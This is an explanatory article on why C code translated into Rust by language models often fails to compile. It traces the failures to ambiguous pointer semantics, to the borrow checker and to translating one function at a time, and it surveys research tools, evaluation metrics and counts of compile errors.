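# Why code translated by language models fails to compile: pointer meaning and missing context in C-to-Rust translation

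## C pointers, Rust's rules and translation one function at a time

Operating systems, embedded devices and network software still depend on enormous amounts of code in C, a programming language from the early 1970s. C gives programmers direct control over memory and checks very little of what they do with it. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, offers similar speed and control but has stricter rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory, and when. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects code that breaks these rules. Many organisations want to move old C code to Rust, and in the last few years researchers and companies have started using large language models to translate it. The models write fluent Rust, but it often fails to compile. Researchers trace much of the trouble to pointers, the variables that hold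 the memory address of other data.

People translate C to Rust for security. A C program that reads or writes past the end of an array, or uses memory it has already released, may keep running, and attackers exploit such mistakes. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, cite a Microsoft estimate that memory bugs cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in the company's code. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images, meant to remove such flaws. Rudra (2026), in *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*, reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is paying for a three-year doctoral project to automate the translation of hundreds of thousands of lines. Translating that much code by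 hand is too slow. Larson (2025), in *Translating C to Rust*, a set of slides from a firm that builds translation tools, concluded that migration is feasible only if it becomes about ten times more efficient.

### What a C pointer leaves open

Take the shortest possible example, a C declaration of a pointer to a character:

```c
char *p;
```

The declaration specifies the type of the data `p` points to and almost nothing else. That memory may need to be freed exactly once, and the declaration doesn't specify whether the code that holds `p` must do it. `p` may be null, meaning it points to no data. It may point to one character or to ten thousand in a row, since C uses the same type for both. Later code may overwrite the data or only read it.

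C programmers work out how a pointer is meant to be used from comments, naming habits and the rest of the program. The keyword `const` marks data as read-only, but a type conversion elsewhere can remove that restriction. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C data structure with a member `char *arr`. From the definition alone, `arr` could point to a fixed buffer, a single character or data borrowed from another part of the program. Hundreds of lines into the file, the program passes `arr` to `realloc`, the C function that resizes a block of memory, which shows that `arr` is a growable array and that the structure is responsible for it.

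These facts describe what a pointer is for in a program, whether it owns, changes or shares the data it points to, and whether that data may be missing. Researchers in this field call them pointer semantics.

### The Rust types that demand an answer

Rust has no single counterpart to `char *`. The translator must choose among several types, each of which specifies something the C code left open. In the lines below, `T` stands for any type, `i32` is a 32-bit integer, `u8` is a byte, and `n` is an integer variable that the program may change.

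| Type | In one line of code | What it commits the program to |
|---|---|---|
| `Box<T>` | `let a: Box<i32> = Box::new(5);` | `a` owns a single value |
| `Vec<T>` | `let b: Vec<u8> = vec![1, 2, 3];` | `b` owns an array that can grow |
| `&T` | `let c: &i32 = &n;` | `c` may read `n` for a while, without owning it |
| `&mut T` | `let d: &mut i32 = &mut n;` | `d` may read and change `n`, without owning it |
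| `&[T]` | `let e: &[u8] = &b[0..2];` | `e` may read a stretch of an array that `b` owns |
| `Option<&T>` | `let f: Option<&i32> = None;` | the data may be absent, and code must check before using it |
| `*mut T` | `let g: *mut i32 = &mut n;` | nothing: `g` is a raw pointer, as in C |

*Understanding Ownership*, a chapter of Rust's official book, explains that every value has exactly one owner at a time and that the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope, usually at the end of the block that introduced the owner. Ordinary Rust therefore contains no calls to `free`. Assigning a `Box` or a `Vec` to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves ownership, and using the old variable afterward causes error E0382, "borrow of moved value".

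Instead of moving a value, Rust code can borrow it, which gives temporary access through a reference without changing the value's owner. Hong and Ryu show the difference with a small function that rounds a fraction down to a whole number. In C, the function receives the fraction as `struct frac *f`, and the parameter list doesn't show whether the function borrows the fraction or takes ownership of it. If the Rust version takes `&frac`, the caller can keep using the fraction after the call. If it takes `Box<frac>`, the call moves the fraction into the function, which frees it on returning, and any later use in the caller fails to compile.

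The function's other parameter, `int *res`, has the same star after its type as the parameter that becomes a borrow, but good Rust drops it. C programmers often pass in a pointer so that the function can write its result there, while the return value reports success or failure. The Rust version instead returns `Option<i32>`, which holds either the result or nothing.

A translator must also decide how to represent null pointers, because a Rust reference can never be null. Yuan and colleagues treat every C pointer as possibly null and wrap it in `Option`, which adds some needless checks but rules out a crash. The link between items in a C linked list, `struct Node *next`, then becomes `Option<Box<Node>>` if the program allocates and frees the items one by one.

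### Many readers or one writer

Rust's best-known restriction concerns references that exist at the same time. Any number of references may read a value, or a single reference may change it, but the two cannot overlap. The part of the compiler that enforces this is the borrow checker. This program breaks the rule:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
    let first = &scores[0];
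    scores.push(40);
    println!("{first}");
}
```

The compiler stops at the fourth line:

```
error[E0502]: cannot borrow `scores` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable
```

Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, from an annotated edition of the Rust book, explains what would go wrong with a program like this. A vector stores its elements in a block of memory. When the block is full, `push` allocates a larger one, copies the elements into it and frees the old block. The reference `first` would still point to the old block, so the final line would read freed memory. The equivalent C compiles, and may even print the right number most of the time. Swapping the last two lines of the Rust program removes the error, because a borrow lasts only until its last use.

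The rule also rejects programs that contain no bug. In Brown University's *Unsafe Rust*, a function splits an array in two and returns a mutable reference to each half. This is safe because the halves do not overlap, but the borrow checker counts the references as two mutable borrows of the same array and reports error E0499. Rust's designers preferred to reject some good programs rather than let bad ones through. As a result, a correct C program can have no line-by-line Rust translation that the borrow checker will accept.

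Whether translated code compiles often depends on a function's signature, meaning its name, parameter types and return type. *Understand the borrow checker*, a chapter of the guide *Effective Rust*, shows that a caller may pass the same item twice to a function with two `&Item` parameters, but not to one with two `&mut Item` parameters. The C function `swap(int *a, int *b)` works even when `a` and `b` are the same variable. Translated with two `&mut i32` parameters, it compiles on its own, and the error appears later in any caller that passes one variable twice. If the translator instead chooses `&T` and the function body writes to the data, the compiler reports error E0596 in that function and suggests `&mut`.

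Lifetimes complete the rules. A lifetime is the stretch of code over which a reference must stay valid, and the compiler can usually work it out. It cannot when a function takes two references and returns one:

```rust
fn longer(a: &str, b: &str) -> &str
```

Here `&str` is a reference to text. The compiler checks callers against the signature without looking into the body, and this signature doesn't specify whether the result comes from `a` or from `b`, so the compiler reports error E0106, "missing lifetime specifier". Adding a label that ties the result to both inputs fixes this, as in `fn longer<'a>(a: &'a str, b: &'a str) -> &'a str`. Both texts must then remain valid while the result is in use. A data structure that holds a reference also needs such a label.

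A programmer can avoid these rules by using raw pointers, written `*const T` and `*mut T`, which may be null, may point to overlapping memory and never trigger automatic cleanup. Any Rust code may create a raw pointer, but only code in a block or function marked `unsafe` may dereference it, which means access the data it points to. The `unsafe` keyword permits five extra operations, including dereferencing raw pointers and calling other unsafe functions. The programmer is responsible for memory safety in those operations, but the borrow checker still checks ordinary references inside the block.

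Safe Rust also relies on unsafe code in the standard library. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported memory-safety bugs in Rust's core libraries, including cases in which purely safe code can trigger undefined behaviour, where the language does not guarantee an operation's outcome. These bugs are for the library's maintainers to fix, and they do not make safe Rust comparable to C. They do mean that "no unsafe code" in a translated program describes only that program's own source.

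### Translation by rules and by language models

The best-known translator, C2Rust, uses no language model. Developed by Immunant and Galois, it parses C code and rewrites each construct according to fixed rules. According to the tool's documentation, Immunant's *C2Rust*, the main goal is to preserve the program's function, so that existing tests still pass after translation. To do this, the tool keeps C's pointers as they are. Its version of `swap` takes two raw pointers and is marked `unsafe` because, according to kirancodes.me's *Humanity is stained by the sins of C*, the C source contains no information about lifetimes or overlap from which the tool could build references. The translated code still calls the C library's `malloc` and `free` to request and release memory. The result nearly always compiles and is about as safe as the original C.

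C2Rust is therefore a first step. Galois' *C2Rust* describes the current practice as running the tool and then having a team of experts finish the conversion by hand. Immunant lists eight significant projects that started from C2Rust output and labels five of them fully safe today, including a video decoder and a file compressor.

Researchers have tried to automate the second step with further rules. The tool Laertes first treats every raw pointer as convertible to a reference, then compiles the program and restores raw pointers where the compiler reports errors. Laertes could convert about 11% of raw pointers on average, according to *Automatic C to Rust Translation*, a survey by the software vendor emmtrix. Crown, a later tool, infers ownership across the whole program before changing anything. Yuan and colleagues ran Crown on 16 C projects and counted 141,866 uses of unsafe code in its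 output. Their own tool, PtrTrans, which uses a language model to translate the C into Rust, left 85. In slides, Larson also criticizes rule-based rewriting for scaling poorly and sees more promise in combining program analysis with language models.

kirancodes.me uses a loop to show a deeper reason why translation rules are not enough. In C, the counter of a `for` loop is a variable with an address, and the loop may pass that address to another function, which may change the counter partway through. Rust's usual loop, `for i in 0..10`, doesn't allow this. Almost no C programmer wants it, but C permits it. A translator that preserves everything C permits produces unsafe Rust, so to produce natural Rust it has to decide which possibilities the programmer never meant to use, and no rule can determine that from the code in general. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool for a US defence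 research programme on translating C to Rust. It says the tool leaves the core of the task to language models because no universal, deterministic translator into safe Rust exists.

Language models do make such guesses. They were trained on a great deal of human-written Rust, so they use `Vec`, references and `Option` where C2Rust would leave a raw pointer. Hong and Ryu point out that C2Rust's output is typically correct but needs improving because it is unsafe and clumsy, while a language model's code looks right but has to be checked to see whether it compiles and still does what the C did.

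### One unit at a time

Real C projects run to thousands or millions of lines, but in the studies that Yuan and colleagues review, translating a whole program in one request works only up to about 600 lines. Most research tools therefore split the project into translation units, usually single functions or data types, and translate each one separately. Agents, which can read files and run tools without step-by-step instructions, don't have to split the project this way. Hong and Ryu summarize the usual workflow as split, translate, check and fix. PtrTrans illustrates this workflow in detail.

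1. An analysis program lists every function, data type and global variable in the C project and records what each one calls or refers to. The outcome is a graph, with code units as points and dependencies as arrows.
2. Some functions call each other in a circle, and then neither can come first. A standard graph method, Tarjan's algorithm, finds these circles, and the tool merges each into one unit. In Quadtree, a small C library for spatial data, the functions `insert_` and `split_node_` call each other, so the model receives them together.
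3. With the circles gone, the tool can sort the units so that each comes after everything it depends on. Basic data types and low-level functions go first, and the functions that call them follow.
4. The model receives the C code of one unit together with the Rust versions of whatever that unit uses. Data types appear in full. For functions the model sees only the signature, which keeps the request short.
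5. The tool adds the new Rust code to the project and compiles. If errors appear, it sends them to the model with the faulty code and asks for a correction, and it repeats this repair loop up to five times. If the unit still fails, the tool discards it and inserts a stub, a function with the intended signature and an empty body, marked `unimplemented!()`. A stub compiles, and stops the program if anything calls it.

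PtrTrans differs from common practice in two ways. It removes C's calls to `free` before translation, because Rust releases memory automatically and leftover calls may lead the model to write unsafe code. It also gives the model facts about each pointer, gathered from the entire project. Yuan and colleagues write that without those facts, the procedure reflects the usual bottom-up way of translating C projects.

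Schesch and Ernst, in *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, describe other systems that choose the signatures of all functions first, then have a model translate each body, and assemble the pieces at the end. In the bottom-up version, the model chooses a function's signature when it translates that function, before it has translated any of the callers, even though much of the evidence about a pointer is in the callers. Functions translated later must fit the types already chosen, or the repair loop must change those types.

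### Compile rate, functional equivalence and unsafe code

Studies judge translations by three measures. The compile rate is the share of translated code that the compiler accepts. Functional equivalence means the translation gives the same outputs as the C code on the tested inputs. The share of unsafe code shows how much of the program the compiler still does not protect.

Yuan and colleagues define the first two per function:

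Compiled = functions with a real, compiling body ÷ functions translated

Equivalent = functions that pass their tests ÷ functions translated

Stubs do not count as compiled, and a function without a test counts as not equivalent. Other studies count whole files or projects, where one bad function can make the whole file or project fail, so a compile rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. Unsafe code has no standard measure. Yuan and colleagues count unsafe functions and expressions, while Schesch and Ernst count lines inside unsafe blocks. *ENCRUST* (2026) also counts raw-pointer declarations and calls to unsafe functions, and *AdaTrans* (2026) reports the rate of unsafe files.

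A translation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because they test different things. The compiler checks that types and borrows fit together, but not that the Rust program computes what the C program did. Schesch and Ernst report an extreme case with SPHINCS+, a digital signature scheme, where C2Rust's translation built for all 128 test cases and passed none. Some of the C files declared that `randombytes` returns a number, and others declared that it returns nothing. C2Rust copied both declarations, and the program compiled but ran incorrectly. Unsafe code also made up 55% of its lines.

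Low counts of unsafe code can also mislead, because the code may not compile. On seven command-line programs, *ENCRUST* found that a rival tool, EvoC2Rust, scored better on several measures of unsafe code, but none of its seven translations compiled.

Improving one measure can also worsen another. When *His2Trans* (2026) translated functions without any repair, 95.82% of the code compiled and it passed 39.29% of the tests. A repair loop for each function raised these rates to 100% and 94.92%. It also raised the share of unsafe code from 15.95% to 22.52%, since the model often suppressed an error by using low-level, C-like constructions. A later pass over the whole project lowered the share to 16.35%.

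Some compile rates are high because of how the tool works or how the rate is calculated. C2SaferRust starts from C2Rust's output and has a language model rewrite it piece by piece. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) explains that C2SaferRust keeps a rewritten function only if it compiles and passes the tests, and otherwise keeps C2Rust's unsafe original. All eight projects in that paper's comparison therefore built, which is little evidence of the quality of the model's rewrites. Schesch and Ernst cite figures for a different set of 21 programs, where C2SaferRust's output built for 19. *AdaTrans* reports 98.98% for a plain language model with no repair, but that is the estimated chance that at least one of 100 separate attempts compiles. A model whose attempts at a function each compile only 4.5% of the time would do about as well, since 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.99.

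Functional equivalence rates can also mislead, because an error in one function can make the functions that call it fail their tests. When PtrTrans translated urlparser, a C library of 21 functions for parsing URLs, every translated function compiled but only 36.8% passed their tests. Many of the failures came from an error in `get_parser`, which ten other functions call. After Yuan and colleagues corrected it by hand, the pass rate rose to 94.7%.

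## What a single function cannot reveal about its pointers

A model that translates one function at a time has to choose Rust types before it has seen most of the program. Yuan and colleagues trace many compile errors to that choice. Their explanation depends on four claims:

1. One C signature can correspond to several Rust signatures.
2. The facts that decide between them often lie in other functions or files: who frees the data, who writes to it, who else holds a pointer to it.
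3. A tool that translates called functions before their callers fixes each signature before the model has seen the callers.
4. Rust's compiler checks a call against the called function's signature and ignores its body, so a wrong signature can cause an error far from the mistake.

If all four are true, functions can compile one by one and still fail to compile together, however much Rust the model knows.

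### One C function, three Rust signatures

Take a linked list in which each item holds a number and a pointer to the next item. This C function returns whatever follows the first item:

```c
struct node *rest(struct node *n) {
    return n->next;
}
```

The body neither writes to memory nor frees any. Here are three ways to use it, leaving out checks for null:

```c
printf("%d", rest(list)->value);   /* reads the second item */

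rest(list)->value = 7;             /* changes the second item */

struct node *tmp = rest(list);     /* removes the first item */
free(list);
list = tmp;
```

C accepts all of them. In Rust, each one calls for a different signature:

| Rust signature | Use it suits | Problem for other callers |
|---|---|---|
| `fn rest(n: &Node) -> Option<&Node>` | Reading | A caller that writes to the item gets error E0594, because it assigns through a read-only reference |
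| `fn rest(n: &mut Node) -> Option<&mut Node>` | Changing | A caller that has only a `&Node` gets error E0308, "mismatched types" |
| `fn rest(n: Box<Node>) -> Option<Box<Node>>` | Removing | A caller that goes on using the list gets error E0382, because the call moved the list into the function |

Each version has a one-line body and compiles on its own. Nothing in the C function favours one over the others.

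The keyword `const` doesn't settle such cases either. C's standard function `strchr`, which searches a string for a character, has long taken a `const` pointer and returned a writable pointer into the same string, so that one function could serve callers whether or not they modify the string.

A translator could avoid the choice by writing all three versions. Rust's standard library does this with `iter`, `iter_mut` and `into_iter`, which go through a collection by reading, changing or consuming it. This is easy for a one-line function but much harder for a data structure, because each field has a single type that every function using it must accept.

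### Facts in other functions and files

The model usually translates data types first, so it chooses a field's type before it translates any function that uses the field. The pointer `arr`, whose purpose was unclear in the earlier example, is a field of `string_table_t`, a structure in the C program libtree. A call to `realloc` on line 330 enlarges the array it points to. If the model has made the field a fixed-length array, `[u8; N]`, the Rust version of that code cannot enlarge it, whereas it could enlarge a `Vec<u8>`.

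This example is weaker than it looks, though, because a good model might well guess `Vec<u8>` from the structure's definition alone. The other two fields are named `n` and `capacity`, which C programmers commonly use for the number of elements in a growable array and the space allocated for them.

Ownership can be harder to guess. In Quadtree, the function `insert_` contains the assignment `root->point = point`. The line looks the same whether the node takes ownership of the point or only refers to one that other code will free. A separate cleanup function, `quadtree_free_node`, frees `node->point`, so the node owns the point and the Rust field should be a `Box`. Yuan and colleagues treat storing a pointer in a structure as a transfer of ownership only if they find such cleanup code. These single cases don't show how often the deciding fact lies outside the function.

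### Types chosen before the callers appear

In the bottom-up workflow, the model translates `insert_` before its caller, `quadtree_insert`. The request also provides little information about the functions that `insert_` calls, since it includes only their signatures.

A tool that translates functions before their callers can still give the model information about those callers. It could add the C code of every caller to the request, although a widely used function may have hundreds. PtrTrans instead supplies a summary of facts about each pointer. Translating callers first would create the reverse problem, because the model would have to choose how to call a function before it had information about what the function does with its arguments.

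Translating parts of a program independently can also produce incompatible types. In *Translating C To Rust: Lessons from a User Study*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two tools based on language models, Flourine and Vert, on eight C programs of 322 to 536 lines. Both tools expect components that the model can translate and test separately. When functions `f` and `h` both call `g`, one component contains `f` and `g` and another contains `h` and `g`, so the model translates `g` twice. The two versions often had incompatible types, and the researchers could not merge them. Some components compiled, but none of the eight programs compiled as a whole. The models were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the first half of 2024, so the result is little guide to what current models can do. However, any model can still produce conflicting versions of `g` if it translates each one without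 the other in its input.

### Checking by signature alone

Rust's borrow checker works on one function at a time, according to *The Borrow Checker*, an early piece of documentation for the compiler. At a call, it uses the called function's signature, not its body, as the tutorial *Borrow checking* explains. Klabnik writes in *Rust's Golden Rule* that programmers have to write signatures out in full because, if the compiler inferred them from function bodies, an edit to a body could change the signature and stop calls in other files from compiling.

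The rule has a side effect that matters for translated C. Suppose `p` is a structure with two number fields, `x` and `y`:

```rust
let a = &mut p.x;
let b = &mut p.y;
*a += *b;
```

The compiler accepts this code because the two references lead to different fields. Now suppose that two small functions return the references instead:

```rust
let a = x_mut(&mut p);
let b = y_mut(&mut p);   // error E0499
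*a += *b;
```

The call to `x_mut` borrows all of `p` for as long as `a` is in use. The function needs a single field, but that is visible only in its body, which the compiler ignores when it checks the call.

Some wrong signatures cause a compile error in the function's own body, so the model can correct them immediately. But a needless `&mut T` causes no error until a caller needs a second reference to the same data, as with `swap`. By then, much of the translated code may depend on the signature.

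Yuan and colleagues ran a version of their tool without its pointer facts on avl, a small C program for balanced search trees. When the model translated `deleteNode`, the compiler reported a type mismatch in a call to `height`, which the model had already translated. The call passed an `Option<&Box<Node>>`, but `height` expected an `Option<&Node>`. The model changed `height` to match the call, which caused type errors in other code that used `height`, and the tool got stuck in a series of useless repairs. The right correction was to leave `height` alone and add `.as_deref()` at the call, which turns a reference to a box into a reference to its contents.

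### Inserting a point into a quadtree

All four claims come together in Quadtree. A quadtree stores points by dividing an area into four quarters, each quarter into four smaller ones, and so on. To add a point, `quadtree_insert` calls `insert_`, which finds the right place for it:

```c
insert_(tree, tree->root, point, key);
tree->length++;
```

Here `tree` is the whole structure. It contains the root node, the number of points and `key_free`, a pointer to a function that disposes of the data a user has attached to a point.

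Yuan and colleagues show a translation by ChatGPT-4o. The model made `tree` a mutable reference, which is reasonable, since `tree->length++` changes the tree. But the call passes the tree and also its root, which is part of the tree. The compiler responded that it "cannot borrow `*tree` as mutable more than once at a time". Without the null checks and the key, the error and its repair look like this:

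```rust
// Version 1: error E0499, two mutable borrows
fn insert_(tree: &mut Quadtree, root: &mut Node, point: Box<Point>) -> bool
insert_(tree, &mut tree.root, point)

// Version 2: error E0502, a read-only and a mutable borrow
fn insert_(tree: &Quadtree, root: &mut Node, point: Box<Point>) -> bool
insert_(tree, &mut tree.root, point)

// Version 3: compiles
fn insert_(key_free: KeyFree, root: &mut Node, point: Box<Point>) -> bool
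insert_(tree.key_free, &mut tree.root, point)
```

Neither `insert_` nor any function it calls writes to the tree through `tree`, so a read-only reference is enough for that parameter. Version 2 makes this change but fails to compile with a different error, because a read-only reference to the whole tree still overlaps with a mutable reference to its root.

Only one function in the rest of the program, `reset_node`, uses `tree`, and it reads only `key_free`, so version 3 passes `key_free` by itself. The compiler can now determine that the call uses two different fields of the tree, as it could with `p.x` and `p.y`. Every other call to `insert_` has to change as well.

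Only `quadtree_insert`, which the model translates later, shows that `root` and `tree` overlap. Only the bodies of the functions below `insert_` show that `key_free` is the only field of `tree` that the code needs. A model could guess the overlap from the names `tree` and `root`, but it could hardly guess that one field would be enough. The repair would also fail if `insert_` had to search the rest of the tree while changing a node, because there would be no single field to pass. The translator would then have to reorganise the code.

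### What one function does reveal

Many pointers never leave the function that declares them, so that function contains all the evidence needed to choose their Rust types. *PR2* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to improve C2Rust's output, having a language model replace raw pointers inside individual functions while leaving every signature unchanged. One example is `xstrtoimax`, which converts text to an integer. One of its pointers holds memory from `malloc` that no other pointer shares and that is freed before the function ends, so it becomes an `Option<Box<c_char>>`. Another steps through the input text without changing it, so it becomes a slice, a reference to a stretch of an array.

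Across 28 C projects of 437 to 136,421 lines, the tool removed 2,057 of the local raw pointers, or 13.22%. Local pointers should be the easiest to remove, so this small share suggests that missing context is not the only obstacle. The model, gpt-4o-mini, was small even for 2024. Keeping the function signatures also limits the benefit. For example, `xstrtoimax` still receives its text through a raw pointer after the rewrite.

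Some signatures are clear from the function body too. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of `create_sequence` in *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis*. The function allocates an array, fills it with numbers and returns it, and the C caller must free it. The Rust version returns an `Option<Vec<i32>>`, so the caller no longer calls `free`. Their tool, SACTOR, gets the ownership and mutability of parameters and return values from Crown's program analysis, and lets the language model work out the pointers in local variables.

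Names and comments also help. Zhou and colleagues have the model translate functions from the original C, partly because C2Rust's output lacks the comments. A comment such as "caller must free the result" would settle the choice between a borrow and a `Box`. But C doesn't enforce comments, and they can be out of date.

### Ways around the missing facts

A model that lacks these facts about a function's pointers can still write Rust that compiles, most simply by keeping raw pointers, which work with almost any caller. Yuan and colleagues' argument is therefore about safe Rust.

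Raw pointers can also end up in functions that look safe. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes `dot_or_dotdot`, a function from which the tool C2SaferRust removed the `unsafe` label even though it still reads text through a raw pointer that its caller supplies. A programmer who calls the function gets no warning that a bad pointer could corrupt or crash the program.

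Copying, which Rust programmers call cloning, is another way out. In the quadtree, version 2 compiles if the call passes a copy of the tree:

```rust
insert_(&tree.clone(), &mut tree.root, point)
```

The result would be correct, but the program would copy every stored point each time it added one. Copying is a more serious problem when a function is supposed to change the data, because the function changes only the copy and the compiler reports no error.

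Rust also has types for data that several parts of a program share. `Rc<T>` counts the owners of a value and frees it when the last one is gone. `RefCell<T>` checks borrows at run time instead of compile time. Together they allow patterns close to C's, but conflicting borrows that the compiler would have rejected now make the program panic.

Such a model can still produce code that compiles, but only with unsafe operations, needless copying or failures at run time.

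### What the whole program cannot settle

Even with the whole program available, no tool can always determine which pointers lead to the same data. If a program runs a long computation and then sets `q = p`, the two pointers share data only if the computation ends. Deciding whether an arbitrary program ends is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Practical tools therefore approximate and, to stay safe, assume that two pointers may overlap whenever they can't rule it out.

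*Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust* (Emre, Boyland and colleagues, 2023) measures how many pointers such caution leaves raw in the output of Laertes, a rule-based tool. Many C pointers have to stay raw for unrelated reasons, such as arithmetic on addresses, so the researchers replaced every such operation with a stand-in that kept the same links between pointers. The altered programs no longer did anything useful, but Laertes could now try to turn every pointer into a reference. Across 14 programs, it succeeded for only 12% of the pointers.

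The main reason was that one raw pointer makes others raw. In the assignments `z = x` and `z = y`, if `x` must stay raw, `z` must be raw too because it receives the value of `x`. Laertes assumes that both sides of an assignment have the same type, so it also makes `y` raw, although no data passes from `x` to `y`. The same happens across function calls. If one caller passes a raw pointer, every other caller of that function must do the same. In tmux, a terminal program with about 41,000 lines of C, four raw pointers can make 85% of the 4,635 pointers raw.

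An analysis that follows the direction of each assignment is much more precise. Under the simple analysis, about 7% of the pointers in tmux could each force at most 1% of the program's pointers to be raw. That share rose to 89% when the analysis took direction into account, and to 93% when it also distinguished between callers of a function. This last analysis took 25 hours and 27 GiB of memory on tmux, and it had not finished after a week on libxml2, a library for reading XML files.

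More precise knowledge helps only if the translator can express it in Rust. Emre and colleagues did so by inserting conversions from references to raw pointers, which stopped the spread at chosen places and raised the share of converted pointers from 12% to 21%. They also proposed duplicating functions, much like the three versions of `rest`, but left that for later work. Their figures apply to tools that keep the structure of the C program. The study deliberately excludes other changes a language model can make, such as replacing a pointer with an array index or a whole loop with a library call.

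### Code that has to change shape

In some C code, two pointers share data in a way that safe references cannot copy, however much the translator knows. Li and colleagues found an example in `fmt`, a Unix program that formats text. Reduced to its pointers, the code that centres a line works roughly like this:

```c
char *start = read_line(file);
for (char *p = start; *p != '\0'; p++) {
    if (*p == '\t') *p = ' ';        /* writes through p */
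    if (still_in_indent) start++;    /* skips leading spaces */
}
puts(start);                         /* reads through start */
```

In Rust, `p` would have to be a mutable reference for the whole loop, but the loop also uses `start`, which leads to the same text. No translation can keep this structure and turn both pointers into references. A Rust programmer would drop the pointers and describe the result:

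```rust
let text = line.trim_start().replace('\t', " ");
```

The file compressor bzip2 contains a different kind of sharing. One of its structures holds two arrays and several pointers into them, and a separate function sets up those pointers. A safe Rust structure can't normally hold references to data it owns, so a translator might store positions in the arrays instead.

Programmers can also do the redesign in C, before translation. In *Scylla*, Fromherz and Protzenko (2024) ask programmers to make the original code more structured until fixed rules can translate it into safe Rust. The rules replace pointer arithmetic with slices and determine which borrows must be mutable. The C code translated in the paper needed only small changes, but the method covers only a subset of C.

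### How people translated C

Li and colleagues ran their user study to see how people handle these problems. In April 2024, students in a computer security course each received one of the eight C programs and had 20 days to translate it without unsafe code. They knew C but had little experience with Rust. The researchers analysed the work of 33 students, who produced 31 complete translations that compiled.

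The students rarely translated pointers one for one. Where several C pointers led to the same data, 25 of the 31 translations left some of the pointers out, often because a type such as `String` made them unnecessary. Thirteen copied the data, and none used reference counting for it. The students also changed many function signatures. In translations of the urlparser library, on average 15 of the 18 functions that the students kept had a different signature from the C original.

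Seventeen students also handed in an early version that compiled, and ten of them had changed some of its types by the end. The students had the whole program in front of them and could revise earlier decisions. When a tool makes each signature final at the first attempt, its model works without the whole program and cannot revise those decisions.

The study can't show how much of the students' success came from seeing the whole program, because no group worked function by function. The students also had the compiler, the web and almost three weeks. Thirty-one of the 33 tried language models, and 20 of them found the generated code full of errors and hard to debug.

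For comparison, the researchers looked at uutils, in which more experienced developers rewrote the standard GNU command-line tools in Rust. They found only nine similar pairs among 142 C functions and 165 Rust functions. But the uutils developers were writing a new implementation rather than translating the C, so they had little reason to make their code resemble it.

The students' redesigns removed all three known memory vulnerabilities in the C programs but also changed what the programs did. On automatically generated inputs, none of the 31 translations completely matched its original, and 27 behaved differently on more than half of the tests. Some differences were improvements, as when Rust stopped at an invalid memory access that C would have let through. Others were logic errors. Many came from the choice of type. For example, Rust's `String` accepts only UTF-8 text, while a C `char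 *` can point to any bytes.

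## Counts of compile errors in translated code

The quadtree example shows how missing facts about a pointer can stop a translation from compiling, but not how often this happens. Several research teams have collected failed translations and sorted the compiler's messages. In most of their counts, missing names and mismatched types are the most common errors, and borrow conflicts are much less common. These counts are only weak evidence against an explanation based on pointers, because error codes don't reliably identify the underlying mistakes and some of the tasks gave the models few decisions to make about pointers.

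Most of the models in these studies came out between 2023 and 2025, so their failure rates are outdated. A July 2026 study has figures for newer models.

### Adding functions to a Rust project

Ou, Liu and colleagues (2024) give one of the most detailed counts in *RustRepoTrans*. They matched functions between the Rust versions of open-source projects and the C, Java or Python versions. In each of their 375 tasks, a model translates a C, Java or Python function into Rust, given the Rust function's signature and the Rust functions, data types, variables and libraries that the translation needs. The seven models in the paper's revised version range from GPT-4 (June 2023) to DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025).

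The models failed 1,748 times, and in 1,614 of those cases, or 92.3%, the code did not compile. Pan and colleagues' *Lost in Translation* (2024) covers other target languages. There, compile errors made up 58.3% of the failures in Python, 74.1% in Java, 74.6% in C++ and 83.3% in C. Ou and colleagues link their higher figure to the strict checks that come with Rust's ownership model and borrow checker. The two studies used different tasks, though, and the ten commonest error codes have little to do with borrowing:

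| Code | Count | What the compiler objects to |
|---|---|---|
| E0599 | 4,079 | A method that the type doesn't have |
| E0425 | 2,095 | An unknown variable or function |
| E0308 | 1,035 | A value of the wrong type |
| E0277 | 976 | A type that lacks a required trait |
| E0609 | 906 | A field that the structure doesn't have |
| E0433 | 639 | An unknown package, module or type |
| E0061 | 343 | The wrong number of arguments in a call |
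| E0252 | 290 | Two imports with the same name |
| E0432 | 287 | An import that the compiler can't find |
| E0616 | 187 | Use of a private field |

A method is a function attached to a type, like `push` for vectors. A trait is a set of methods that a type can implement, for example to print or copy its values.

The failed samples averaged 7.7 compile errors each, about 12,400 in total. About 64% of these errors come from methods, names, fields, modules and imports that don't exist. The table does not list E0502 or the other borrow errors from the earlier examples.

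Ou and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. Two annotators, each with more than six years of programming experience, read the error messages together with the code, created categories as they went and discussed their disagreements. Another author then labelled 50 cases independently and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.885, where 1 means perfect agreement).

The annotators attributed 73.9% of the errors to misread differences between the languages, 22.4% to misread features of Rust itself, and the rest to slips such as a missing bracket. In many of the errors in the largest group, the model assumed that a function or variable from the original program existed in the same form in the Rust version. These two assumptions caused 63.5% of all the errors. They often concern how a project is organised more than any difference between the languages, so the group's name is a little misleading.

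Borrow conflicts belong to a smaller category for misread "variable states", which also covers undeclared and private variables. In one example, a model wrote `hashit(sha, date, &h, &mut h)`, which borrows `h` for reading and for writing in the same call. The category makes up at most 6.3% of the errors, because 22.4% concern Rust itself and misread data types account for 16.1 percentage points of that.

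These low counts are weak evidence against Yuan and colleagues' explanation. People had already written every signature, so the models did not have to decide whether a parameter should own or borrow its data. The counts also combine C with Java and Python, which have no C-style pointers.

### Names in files the model hasn't seen

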